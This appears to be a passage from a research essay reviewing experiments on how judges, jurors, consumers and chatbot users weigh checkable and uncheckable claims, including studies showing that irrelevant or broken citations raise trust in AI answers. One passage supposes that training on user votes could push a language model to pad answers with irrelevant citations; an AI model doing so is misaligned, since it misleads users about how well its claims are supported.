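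With plans that were always binding, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.5 for both verifiable and unverifiable messages. A sender who can't lie should plan to send a blank whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A blank then means red half the time, so the receiver may as well guess red, and the sender wins two rounds in three. A sender who can lie gets the same result by planning to say "red" in all those cases. But the correlation was 0.77 for verifiable messages and 0.34 for unverifiable ones, or 0.68 and 0.22 with the guesses receivers actually made. Fréchette and colleagues think some senders overlooked the value of a binding plan and did what would have been best without one. Those senders revealed a red ball if they couldn't lie and said "red" every time if they could. In the version published in *Econometrica* in 2022, the researchers argue that this gives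 verifiable information a practical value that the theory doesn't predict.

In theory, receivers should also assume the worst of a sender who withholds something. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An adjudicator who never learns whether a decision was right has no such feedback.

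Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tried to correct this trust in silence. In their game, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or says nothing. The sender earns more the higher the receivers guess, and receivers earn more the closer they guess to the number. By the unravelling argument, receivers should take silence to mean a 1, but their guesses after silence were too high. Letting two receivers talk for up to a minute made no difference, and neither did presenting the sender as a restaurant owner and the number as a hygiene rating. Senders were partly at fault, since those with middling numbers would have earned more by revealing them more often.

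### Experts who disagree

A second advocate might make up for a receiver's lack of suspicion. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment in which 324 students answered maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test, each with two possible answers. They had 60 seconds per problem, and won 50 cents for a right answer or lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, two of the students, serving as experts, saw the correct answer, and each told the others "a" or "b". One expert earned money for every student who got the problem right, the other for every student who got it wrong. Everybody knew this, but the students answering did not know which expert was which.

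In theory, the students should have ignored both experts. If the experts disagreed, the students couldn't tell which one to believe, and if the experts agreed, both might be lying. In practice, agreement was a very good sign that the answer was correct. Both experts gave the wrong answer only twice in the basic version of the experiment, and students who heard the correct answer from both were 37 percentage points more likely to get the problem right than students in the same version who did not. Most of the benefit of having two experts came from these cases. Overall, competition by itself raised the chance of a correct answer by 14 percentage points, a gain of borderline statistical significance.

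Boudreau and McCubbins then added fines for lying, and checks in which the experimenter replaced a false answer with the true one before passing it on. They also ran a version in which the experts could argue, each taking up to three turns to give reasons.

| Added to the competition | Change in how often experts told the truth | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
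| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Certain check | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

The changes are in percentage points. The comparison for truthfulness is with experts who competed without any of these additions, and the comparison for correct answers is with students who worked alone. (Blank answers counted as wrong, which is how the gains can exceed 50 points.)

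A $1 fine made experts about as truthful as a $15 one, although a lie could earn the opposing expert as much as $5.50. The threat of a check did not reliably make experts more honest unless those caught lying were fined, because a liar otherwise lost nothing by trying. Students still benefited from the checks because the experimenter had corrected some or all of the false answers. Most judges have a harder task, since they must do the checking themselves and then decide what to make of everything else. In the game described in *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media*, senders chose how accurate to be. Competition between senders made them more accurate, but fact-checking did not.

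When the experts exchanged reasons, students did much better than those whose experts gave only an answer. They did so even though the experts always disagreed, because the one who gained from right answers always told the truth and the other always lied. The students probably did better because a reason in mathematics can be easier to check than the answer it supports. A student who can't solve an equation in a minute may still be able to check that a proposed solution fits.

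People who know less about the subject may be less able to make such checks. In *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), hearing two competing experts did not bring students who were weak at mathematics up to the level of the stronger ones.

### Choosing between rivals

Competition can make judges less careful when they have to pick one of the rivals, as when a client chooses between two builders. Burdea and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which receivers saw the evidence a sender had chosen to disclose and then said how much they would pay. Some receivers dealt with one sender, while others saw messages from four and picked one before naming a price. Those who could choose were less sceptical. Penczynski and Zhang suggest that choosing may have given them an illusion of control, and Burdea and colleagues offer a similar explanation for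 why receivers who picked their own card were so lenient.

*What makes communication informative?*, by Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal, reports an experiment in which receivers had no evidence at all. Two senders each had a quality between 0 and 50. Both senders knew the two numbers, and the receiver knew neither. The receiver picked one sender and earned that sender's quality, while the sender who was picked earned 50 and the other earned nothing. The 225 participants, at a university in Istanbul, communicated in one of three ways. Senders could state a single number for their own quality, write one message of up to 500 characters, or answer the receiver's questions for three and a half minutes in a private online chat.

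Receivers picked the better sender 49.6% of the time both when they saw only numbers and when they read a message, which is no better than chance. With the chat, they were right 64.0% of the time. The worse sender usually lied in all three versions. When senders could state only a number, the better ones usually exaggerated too, perhaps because they expected their rivals to. When senders could choose their own words, the better ones who named their own quality did so truthfully about nine times in ten.

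Anbarci and colleagues say the chat had an advantage because questioning led more senders to give exact figures, and those figures were useful when the two senders' accounts pointed to the same person. In the chats, 89% of senders gave exact figures for both qualities, compared with 48% of those who wrote a single message. In the 12 chats where all four figures were exact and the accounts agreed, receivers chose correctly 11 times.

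This can't be the whole explanation, because the senders contradicted each other in 99 of the 125 chats, and receivers still chose correctly in 58 of those. That is only a little better than chance, but it accounts for about half of the chat's total advantage over guessing. Receivers may have noticed hesitation or a change of story. About 30% of the worse senders who gave both figures in the chat swapped them, claiming the rival's quality as their own, and this lie was hard to spot.

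However, Anbarci and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Belot and van de Ven in which questioning did not make people better at detecting deception in a buyer–seller game. Questions may be more useful with two senders, because the receiver can confront one with what the other just said.

### What the games leave out

None of these experiments reproduces a dispute in which each side makes both checkable and uncheckable claims. In Burdea and colleagues' experiment, the receiver could check one claim and had to take the other on trust, but both came from the same sender. Boudreau and McCubbins used two opposed experts, but the experimenter did the checking. So no receiver had to compare a confirmed claim from one side with an unconfirmed claim from the other, as a judge in such a dispute must.

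The claims also have very little content. Before the sender speaks, a 9 is as likely as a 3, so the receiver has no reason to find one claim more plausible than another. The adjudicator in the deposit dispute, by contrast, can ask whether tenants normally confess to landlords over the telephone, or whether a letting agent would promise to waive a charge. Such background knowledge may help a judge assess an uncheckable claim, but an advocate can also use it to design a plausible lie. Montero and Sheth's restaurant labels don't test this, because the hygiene rating was still a random number, with every value equally believable.

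The experimenter also decides in advance what is relevant. Everyone knows that the two cards count equally and that a total of 11 wins, so nobody can argue that the blue card matters more, whereas the landlord and the tenant can argue over the word "marked". The students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment came closest to this kind of argument when they exchanged reasons, but they could test a reason against a problem with one correct answer.

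## Do people trust a claim more because it could be checked?

Receivers in most of these games learned the truth about something before they decided. Outside the laboratory, people often don't check. The adjudicator in the deposit dispute may notice that the landlord's photographs carry dates and believe the dates without opening the files. Doing so means trusting the claim more because it could be checked.

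It can be reasonable to trust a claim somewhat more because it could be checked. Suppose the worktop was clean in half of all disputes, and every landlord with a clean worktop says so. If nobody could check, perhaps 90% of the other landlords would say it too, and a judge who hears the claim should give it a 53% chance of being true. If a check is possible and a landlord caught lying loses the case, perhaps only 30% of the others would risk it, and the judge should raise that chance to 77%, even without checking anything. The increase depends entirely on the advocate's fear of getting caught, which may require the threat of a fine, as Boudreau and McCubbins found.

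### Search, experience and credence claims

Economists classify claims about products by when a buyer can check them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can learn before paying, from experience qualities, which the buyer learns only by using the product. The price of canned tuna is a search quality and its taste is an experience quality. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase. One of their examples is repair work, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether the car needed the new part.

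A single advertisement can make all three kinds of claim. Serota (2011), in *Marketing Deception*, gives the example of a restaurant that promises a delicious meal for $8.99, made with only the best ingredients. A customer can read the price on the menu and judge the taste by eating, but has to trust the restaurant about the ingredients.

Sellers have more reason to be honest about claims that buyers can easily check. A restaurant that misstates its price will annoy customers before they order. If it falsely claims that its food is good, customers will find out after one meal and not return. If it lies about its ingredients, customers may not find out and may keep coming back for years. Buyers who follow this reasoning should doubt search claims, such as the price, least and credence claims, such as the ingredients, most.

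Ford, Smith and Swasy (1990), in *Consumer Skepticism of Advertising Claims*, tested these predictions in an experiment with adult consumers. People doubted experience claims more than search claims, and subjective claims more than objective ones. But they did not doubt credence claims more than experience claims.

Serota found the same pattern among 1,507 US adults, who each judged whether eight marketing claims were true. Serota wrote true and false versions of claims about 24 products, with eight products for each of the three types of claim, and varied how many of each participant's eight claims were true. The student coders in the table had helped sort the products into these types.

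| | Search | Experience | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a buyer can check | Before paying | After use | At great expense, if at all |
| Claims judged true | 63.8% | 51.7% | 53.7% |
| Claims judged true, with a brand name | 68.4% | 53.1% | 57.3% |
| Claims judged true, without a brand name | 59.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Agreement among student coders on the type | 93–100% | 86–100% | 54–79% |

About half the claims of each type were true, so participants had no good reason within the experiment to believe search claims more. They may have brought the habit from real markets, where sellers have more to lose from a lie that anyone can look up. The two-point difference between experience and credence claims is small enough to be due to chance.

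These results suggest that people notice when a claim would be easy to check but don't penalize a claim that can't be checked. If lay judges do the same, they will doubt the tenant's story about the letting agent's promise no more than a claim that the adjudicator could check with some effort.

There are other explanations, though. Serota's coders had read definitions of the three types and still often disagreed about which claims were credence claims, so ordinary consumers may not recognize them. People can hardly trust a claim less for being uncheckable if they don't realize that it is. The types also involved different products, and some claims may have sounded more plausible than others.

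### Naming a source

An advocate can make a claim easier to check by saying where it came from. O'Keefe (1998), in *Argumentation Explicitness And Persuasive Effect*, combined experiments that compared a message naming its sources with the same message without them. In the 13 comparisons where nothing else differed (2,106 people), the correlation between naming sources and persuasion was 0.073 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.128). This is a small effect, roughly equivalent to 54% of readers agreeing with the version that names its sources and 46% agreeing with the version that doesn't. The correlation between naming sources and how credible people found the message or its author was larger, at 0.169, but it comes from only four comparisons and 553 people.

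O'Keefe also reviewed experiments on how fully a message sets out its case. Messages were more persuasive when they stated their conclusions clearly rather than vaguely, and also when they spelled out their supporting arguments. On average, being explicit seems to help an advocate, even if it might give critics more to attack.

This doesn't show that readers value the chance to check, because a named source also lends its authority to a claim, and most of the sources in these experiments were ones that people would have respected. O'Keefe suggests two ways a citation might persuade. Readers may examine the source, in which case a poor one should do harm, or they may treat any citation as a sign of a good argument, in which case even a poor one should help. In one experiment from the 1970s, citing poor sources seemed to make a message less persuasive than citing none, but in another from that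 decade it made the message more persuasive.

### Citations nobody opens

AI chatbots make this easier to study because an experimenter can attach any link to any answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some participants got links to relevant web pages, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations.

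Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 less. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their estimates put random citations only about 0.13 points above none, which could easily be chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as coming from ten different people, which makes all these differences look more certain than they are.

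Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, provide stronger evidence from a larger experiment. They showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions about public affairs. Adding clickable references raised trust in the answers. Broken or invented references raised it as much as genuine ones did, even though people who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers. The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, including one on policies to fight inflation, but not for those on gun control, immigration or vaccines.

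People report checking more often than this suggests. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verified answers at least some of the time, though not always. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, recorded what 12 students did when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system, and their satisfaction with the answers mostly averaged above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise figures, but Ding and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a much larger group.

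A link may reassure people because they take it as a sign that somebody has already checked the claim, so they would have no need to check it again. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link makes it seem as if "they actually went in and did research".

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about plant care, physics or a drug dose. Some screenshots included source icons, which nobody could open. The icons made little difference, and ratings of accuracy and trust were often no higher than for answers with neither icons nor confidence labels. Links may increase trust only when they look usable, or their effect may be small and depend on the topic. Participants were also poor at judging the answers themselves. On average, they rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63, even though one of the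 incorrect answers told people to water a snake plant every day.

Sources can help people who have a reason to use them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI system. When the answers came with clickable sources, people relied more on the correct answers and less on the incorrect ones. Explanations made them rely more on both. Sources may have made these participants more discerning because they were trying to get the questions right, whereas Li and Aral's participants only had to say how much they trusted what they read.

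Developers also collect votes on which of two AI answers is better. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 12,000 such votes and found that users tended to prefer the answer that cited more sources. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes about as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, where zero would mean no association. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to users for other reasons. But if irrelevant citations do win votes, training a model on those votes will encourage it to add them.

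Experts seem less easily swayed by the number of citations. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, voters clearly preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, controlling for differences such as answer length. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. These voters knew the subject and could open the sources, so the result is weak evidence about lay judges.

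### What liars leave out

Even if people misjudge the value of a citation, checkable details can help show whether an account is true. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and their colleagues based a lie detection method on this idea, which they call the verifiability approach. Liars want to give plenty of detail, because a vague story sounds false, but they also worry that an investigator will check what they say. They can solve this problem by giving details that nobody can check. A truthful person might say, "I rang Anna from the library at ten," while a liar might say, "I walked around for a while and passed a man with a dog."

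Nahari, Vrij and Fisher tested the idea in 2014 by asking people to write about what they had done during a recent half-hour, some truthfully and some not. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truthful writers, but about as many uncheckable ones. Later meta-analyses found a moderate difference of roughly half a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen true account would have more checkable details than a randomly chosen false one about 64% of the time. The method tends to work better if the interviewer says beforehand that investigators may check the details, because truthful people can then add more of them, while liars have few to add.

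Untrained people seem to make little use of such cues. Serota cites a review of 206 studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. In nine studies that Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published in 2023, people did no better than chance when they could use any cue they liked. They did better when the researchers told them to judge only by how detailed the account was. That instruction concerned detail in general, so the result doesn't show whether people could learn to look for checkable detail.

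A liar can also defeat the approach more easily if they are an advocate with time to prepare. A landlord who invents an admission by the tenant can attach it to a real phone call and give the correct date, time and length, none of which shows what the tenant said. The adjudicator should give credit only for details that a check could show to be false if the tenant never made the admission, such as a claim that the tenant repeated it in a text message.

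### When it helps to be untestable

Some beliefs benefit from being impossible to test. In *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability* (2015), Friesen, Campbell and Kay argue that people want their beliefs to support their identity or worldview as well as be accurate, and that a belief gives this support more securely if no evidence can count against it. In one of their experiments, religious participants expressed stronger belief after reading that science could not settle whether God exists.

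People also make their beliefs less testable when the evidence contradicts them. In another experiment, Friesen and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed scientific findings that either agreed or conflicted with their position. Participants on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings conflicted with their position, and a matter of fact when the findings agreed with it.

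This goes further than Ford and colleagues' finding that consumers did not penalize credence claims. The results may differ because people stand to lose different things. A shopper who believes a false claim wastes money, while a believer may lose more by giving up a belief than by being wrong. An adjudicator with no stake in the deposit is probably closer to the shopper. A person rating two AI answers about gun control may be closer to the believer, and may like an argument for their own side more because nobody can refute it.

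## What does one confirmed or refuted claim do to the claims nobody checks?

A judge who checks one claim may learn something about the claims beside it. If the dates on the landlord's photographs turn out to be false, the adjudicator will probably doubt the story of the telephone call, which nobody can check. In the earlier worked example, when the judge chose what to check, a confirmation raised belief in the unchecked claim from 0.60 to 0.67 and a refutation lowered it to 0.50. In experiments with witnesses, lawyers and news headlines, people sometimes react far more strongly than in this example, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

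### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes two experiments that Bell and Loftus published in 1989. In one, college students read a brief summary of a criminal case with two eyewitnesses. The prosecution's witness said the defendant was the culprit, and the defence's witness said he was not. In one version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in another, that he had dropped a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi. Some students also learned that the prosecution witness, when asked, could not remember what the items were.

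Among those students, 47% voted guilty when the defence witness was vague and 6% when that witness named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail had no significant effect. The students apparently took the detail as a sign of a good memory for faces, since they rated the defence witness's memory of the culprit's face more highly when the testimony was detailed.

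Nobody had confirmed that the culprit dropped any Milk Duds. The students knew only that one witness claimed to remember and the other admitted to having forgotten. If 47% and 6% were a single juror's probabilities of guilt, the detail about the sweets would have cut the odds of guilt by a factor of about 14. The real change was probably smaller, because a juror can only convict or acquit, so a modest change in belief can switch the verdict of everyone who was close to the threshold for convicting.

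Even a modest change may have been a mistake, because it makes sense only if people who remember the sweets also tend to remember the face. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details, perhaps because they had been looking at the culprit. If that holds generally, naming the Diet Pepsi should have made the students trust the defence witness's memory for the face slightly less.

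The effect doesn't always appear, though. Bell and Loftus's other experiment found that details unrelated to the crime could also influence judgments of guilt, but Bell and Jones (1994) found no significant effect of minor details on how honest a witness seemed in any of four studies. People may take detail as evidence of a good memory but not of honesty, which would explain why the strongest result came from a case where two people's memories conflicted.

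### A witness caught in a mistake

Cross-examiners often try to discredit a witness by exposing small inconsistencies. Berman, Narby and Cutler tested this tactic by showing people a simulated cross-examination of an eyewitness. Viewers found the witness less credible because of inconsistent testimony, whether about central or peripheral details.

A lay judge can easily check a contradiction, since two incompatible statements can't both be true. Whether it should cast doubt on the rest of the testimony depends on why the witness made it. A witness who lied about the colour of a coat might lie about the face too. But if the witness just forgot the colour, the error shows only a poor memory for that kind of detail, and Wells and Leippe's result suggests that this is no reason to doubt the identification.

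How hard somebody looked for the mistake also matters. A witness who gets 95% of details right and answers questions about 20 of them has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. The jury may hear far more about the one wrong answer than about the other 19. An opponent who chooses what to check will pick the weakest claim, and a judge should allow for that.

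### When confidence backfires

A mistake damages some witnesses' credibility more than others'. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues compared witnesses who sounded confident with witnesses who didn't. In the first experiment, described by Jarrett (2007) in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript about a theft on a university campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half the versions the witness mistakenly said that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

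Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither made a mistake, but less credible when both made the same mistake. A prosecution witness who made the mistake but had admitted being uncertain was as likely to bring a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no mistake.

In the second experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first, participants believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants believed the uncertain one more.

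A Bayesian could reverse their judgment in the same way. Suppose careful witnesses say "I'm certain" only about the kinds of claims they get right 95% of the time, and "I think so" about the kinds they get right 60% of the time. Careless witnesses say "I'm certain" about everything and are right half the time. If a witness who sounds certain is equally likely to be careful or careless, their claim is 72.5% likely to be true, compared with 60% for a claim made with "I think so".

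If a claim the witness was certain about turns out to be wrong, the chance that the witness is careful falls from 50% to 9%, because careless witnesses make such mistakes ten times as often as careful ones (50% against 5%). The chance that any other claim the witness was certain about is true should then fall to 54%, below that of the hedged claim. A mistaken "I think so" would have changed nothing, because in this example only careful witnesses hedge, and they expect to be wrong in four such cases out of ten.

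The direction of Tenney and colleagues' result is therefore reasonable, but whether its size is reasonable depends on how closely the mistake is related to the disputed claim. The researchers warned that a mistake can act like the thirteenth stroke of a clock, which "will cast the other twelve in doubt". All the strokes of a clock come from one mechanism, so a wrong one is a good reason to distrust the others. But a witness who misremembers the morning may still have had a perfect view of the crash. The mistake is a reason to ignore the witness's confident tone, because it shows that the witness sounds certain too easily, but it isn't evidence about where the witness was standing.

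In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. When deciding whom to believe, participants considered whether a witness had been justified in believing what they said, as well as the witness's confidence and accuracy. On this view, a tenant who confidently gives the wrong moving-in date should lose little credibility if the letting agent's letter contained the same wrong date, but more if the tenant had guessed.

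This way of judging a source may not come naturally. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments in which both adults and children aged five and six considered how confident an informant was and how often the informant was right. Only the adults trusted an informant less for being confident about claims that were wrong.

### Promises in an opening statement

Advocates can also fail a check by promising evidence that they never produce. *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial* (Diamond, Casper and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1981 mock-trial experiment by Pyszczynski and colleagues. In some versions, the defence lawyer promised an alibi witness in the opening statement, but the witness never appeared. Jurors who heard the promise were still less inclined to convict than those who did not, apparently because it distorted their memory of the evidence.

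In another version, the prosecutor pointed out that the promised witness had never come, and the advantage disappeared.

An unfulfilled promise of an alibi witness should not help the defense. It suggests that the lawyer once expected to find a witness, but the most likely reasons for the absence are that the witness would not swear to the story or never existed. Jurors who noticed the absence should be at least as ready to convict as if nobody had mentioned an alibi. Those who heard the prosecutor's reminder were. The others were less ready, although they too could have checked the promise by remembering who had testified.

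Trial lawyers expect a broken promise to do more harm than it did in the experiment. Ahlen (1995), in *Opening Statements in Jury Trials*, warns that the defence's credibility will suffer greatly once the other side reminds jurors of the promise. In Diamond and colleagues' account of the experiment, the reminder only cancelled the promise's benefit. If so, a lawyer who thinks the opponent may overlook a broken promise could gain from making an empty one and would risk little apart from professional sanctions.

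The law relies mainly on the opponent to point out when a side hasn't produced the evidence it promised. According to a manual for defence lawyers from the UNC School of Government, prosecutors in North Carolina may point out in closing argument that the defence never produced evidence it promised, and the defence may do the same to them. Judges occasionally step in. Ahlen describes a North Dakota case against a railway company in which the plaintiff's lawyer told the jury that a witness would testify that the company's employees had been drinking. The witness then signed a sworn statement denying any knowledge of this, and the court made the lawyer retract the claim in front of the jury.

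Opening statements may matter less in a longer and more closely contested trial. Diamond and colleagues showed 125 people called for jury service in Illinois a video of a death penalty hearing and asked them repeatedly how they would vote. After the opening statements, 30% changed their minds at least once, though two in five of those had returned to their original vote by the end of the hearing. The prosecutor's opening accurately previewed the evidence, so later testimony gave jurors fewer reasons to change their votes than it would have after a misleading opening.

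### An expert who concedes the point

Pointing something out does not always work. In the same hearing, a psychiatrist for the prosecution testified that the defendant, who had killed a man during a robbery, was certain to kill again unless executed. Jurors could not check this prediction, but the defence lawyer could question the psychiatrist about his or her methods, and Diamond and colleagues varied how well the lawyer did so.

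In the weak cross-examination, the lawyer established only that the psychiatrist testified for the prosecution three-quarters of the time. In the strong one, the psychiatrist also agreed that, according to the best research, two out of three predictions of dangerousness turn out to be wrong. The psychiatrist had never published any findings in a peer-reviewed journal and had not used the standard methods of diagnosis. Jurors gave these responses immediately afterwards:

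| | Weak cross-examination | Strong cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the defence lawyer (out of 7) | 4.05 | 5.28 |
| Rating of the psychiatrist (out of 7) | 5.12 | 4.54 |
| Jurors favouring death | 52.1% | 52.3% |

The lawyer impressed the jurors and the psychiatrist lost a little credibility (a drop of borderline statistical significance), but their votes did not change. In a larger group of jurors who gave their views only after the whole hearing, the strong cross-examination did not significantly lower the psychiatrist's rating. Adding a defence psychiatrist who disagreed made no difference to the votes.

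Diamond and colleagues can largely rule out the possibility that jurors voted on the crime alone and ignored the prediction. In another version, the prosecution psychiatrist said there was about a one-in-three chance of another serious violent act, and votes for death fell to 38.7%, from about half. So the jurors responded to a one-in-three risk when the psychiatrist gave it as a personal opinion, but not when the same psychiatrist conceded under questioning that such predictions were right only one time in three.

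A judge who accepted the concession should have lowered the estimated risk from certainty to about one in three, unless there was good reason to think this psychiatrist much better than others. The psychiatrist offered a reason, claiming to be confident in these predictions whatever the research showed. Jurors had no way to check that claim, but it may have been enough to keep them believing the original prediction despite an error rate that both sides had accepted. These jurors largely disregarded a fact that bore directly on their decision, whereas the students who read about the Milk Duds let an irrelevant detail decide the case.

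### What a missing warning implies

The refuted and unchecked claims discussed so far came from the same person, but social media companies have also put warnings on some false news stories while leaving other stories unlabelled. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested how these warnings affect belief in both kinds of story. In the first experiment, with 5,271 online participants, people who saw warnings on some false headlines believed those headlines somewhat less, and the unlabelled ones slightly more, than a control group who saw no warnings. Participants seem to have assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check.

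In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Those who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings. A third group also saw labels confirming some of the true headlines, and would consider sharing 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly less than the group that saw no labels.

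Pennycook and colleagues show with a formal model that it can be rational to believe unlabelled headlines more when some false ones carry warnings. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers put warnings on 25 of the false ones. Of the 75 that remain, 50 are true, so readers should raise their estimate that an unlabelled headline is true from 50% to 67%. Readers who reason this way will be right on average, but more likely to believe the false headlines that the fact-checkers missed. If the fact-checkers also confirm 25 of the true headlines, the remaining 50 are half true and half false, and the probability returns to 50%.

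Treating the absence of a warning as a sign that a headline is true is reasonable only if warnings are common, and fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post. If 50 of 100 headlines were false and fact-checkers labelled one of them, the chance that an unlabelled headline was true would rise only from 50% to 50.5%.

The effect is small and doesn't always appear. Clayton and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), also put warnings on some false headlines and found no increase in belief in the ones without warnings.

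In a dispute, refuting one claim can either lower or raise a judge's trust in the rest. All the landlord's claims come from the landlord, so a false photograph is a reason to doubt the others, whereas headlines come from many publishers, so a warning on one is little reason to distrust the next. But a judge who hears that an assistant found one false claim among ten may assume that the assistant checked the other nine and found them sound. That assumption is always wrong for claims that nobody could check, such as the telephone call. The headline experiments can't show whether people distinguish uncheckable claims from checkable ones that received no warning, because fact-checkers could have tested any of the headlines.

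As the confirming labels suggest, one remedy is for the assistant to mark each claim as confirmed, refuted or not checked. The judge then has no reason to infer anything from a missing mark.

### Who looks up the record?

Tenney and colleagues' participants turned against the confident witness because the experimenters told them about the mistake. In ordinary life, somebody has to find it. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, studied what happens when finding it takes effort or expense. When people could see how accurate an adviser had been, they gave low ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong, as Tenney and colleagues would predict. When that information was unavailable or had to be bought, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser sounded, the less interested people were in buying the adviser's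 record.

By the arithmetic of the careful and careless witnesses, they should have been more interested in the record of a witness who sounds certain. A witness's record is most useful when the judge can't tell which kind of witness is speaking, which in that example happens only when the witness says "I'm certain". Seeing the record would then move the judge's belief in the claim from 72.5% to either 95% or 50%. A judge who needs to be 70% sure before acting would accept the claim without seeing the record but reject it after seeing a bad one. If the witness says "I think so", the record would leave belief at 60%.

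People may be treating an adviser's confidence as a substitute for their track record. That is sensible if confident advisers are usually right and checking is difficult, but it gives inaccurate advisers a reason to sound certain, because people are then less likely to discover their errors. Making checks easier would help only if people used them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, chatbot users could see a source's address by moving the cursor over a link, but they did so for fewer than one in ten of the answers that had a link.

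## Do jurors give hard evidence too much weight, or too little?

In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe predicted that jurors who heard a precise number would neglect evidence that nobody could measure. Tribe was answering a lawyer, Michael Finkelstein, and a statistician, William Fairley, who wanted expert witnesses to show jurors how to combine statistics with other evidence by Bayes' rule. In their example, a woman has been stabbed to death. Her boyfriend had quarrelled violently with her the night before, and a palm print on the knife resembles his. One person in a thousand has such a print. By their calculation, a juror who had put the chance that the boyfriend was the killer at 25% should raise it to 99.7% after hearing about the print.

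Tribe objected that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the handle, and that somebody might have framed the boyfriend. If a guilty boyfriend had a 10% chance of leaving no matching print, and an innocent one had a 10% chance of being framed, the print raises the probability of guilt only to 75%. Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had overlooked these possibilities because they were hard to fit into the formula, and he expected jurors to do the same. Jurors given a number might also think about who held the knife and forget to ask whether he meant to kill.

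Evidence can be "hard" because it is numerical or because the judge can check it, and it often has only one of these qualities. A DNA statistic is numerical, but jurors cannot verify it because they cannot repeat the laboratory test or survey the population. Any juror can read a dated receipt, which involves no probability. Most of the experiments on Tribe's prediction concern numerical evidence.

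### A hair in a ski mask

Saks and Kidd (1981), by contrast, argued in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* that jurors would probably give numbers too little weight, because people handle descriptions more easily than statistics.

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave 144 students a case to judge. A man in a ski mask had robbed a liquor store. The police caught a suspect nearby who matched the clerk's description of the robber's build and clothing, and found the mask and the money in a bin. On this evidence, the students put the probability of guilt at 25% on average. They then read that a hair from the mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's, and that 2% of people have such hair.

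If a guilty suspect would always match and an innocent one would match 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 50. A 25% probability of guilt means odds of 1 to 3. The match multiplies those odds by 50, giving 50 to 3, or a probability of 94%. (Thompson and Schumann started from each student's own estimate and got an average of 93%.) The students' average answer was 63%, about what a likelihood ratio of five would produce.

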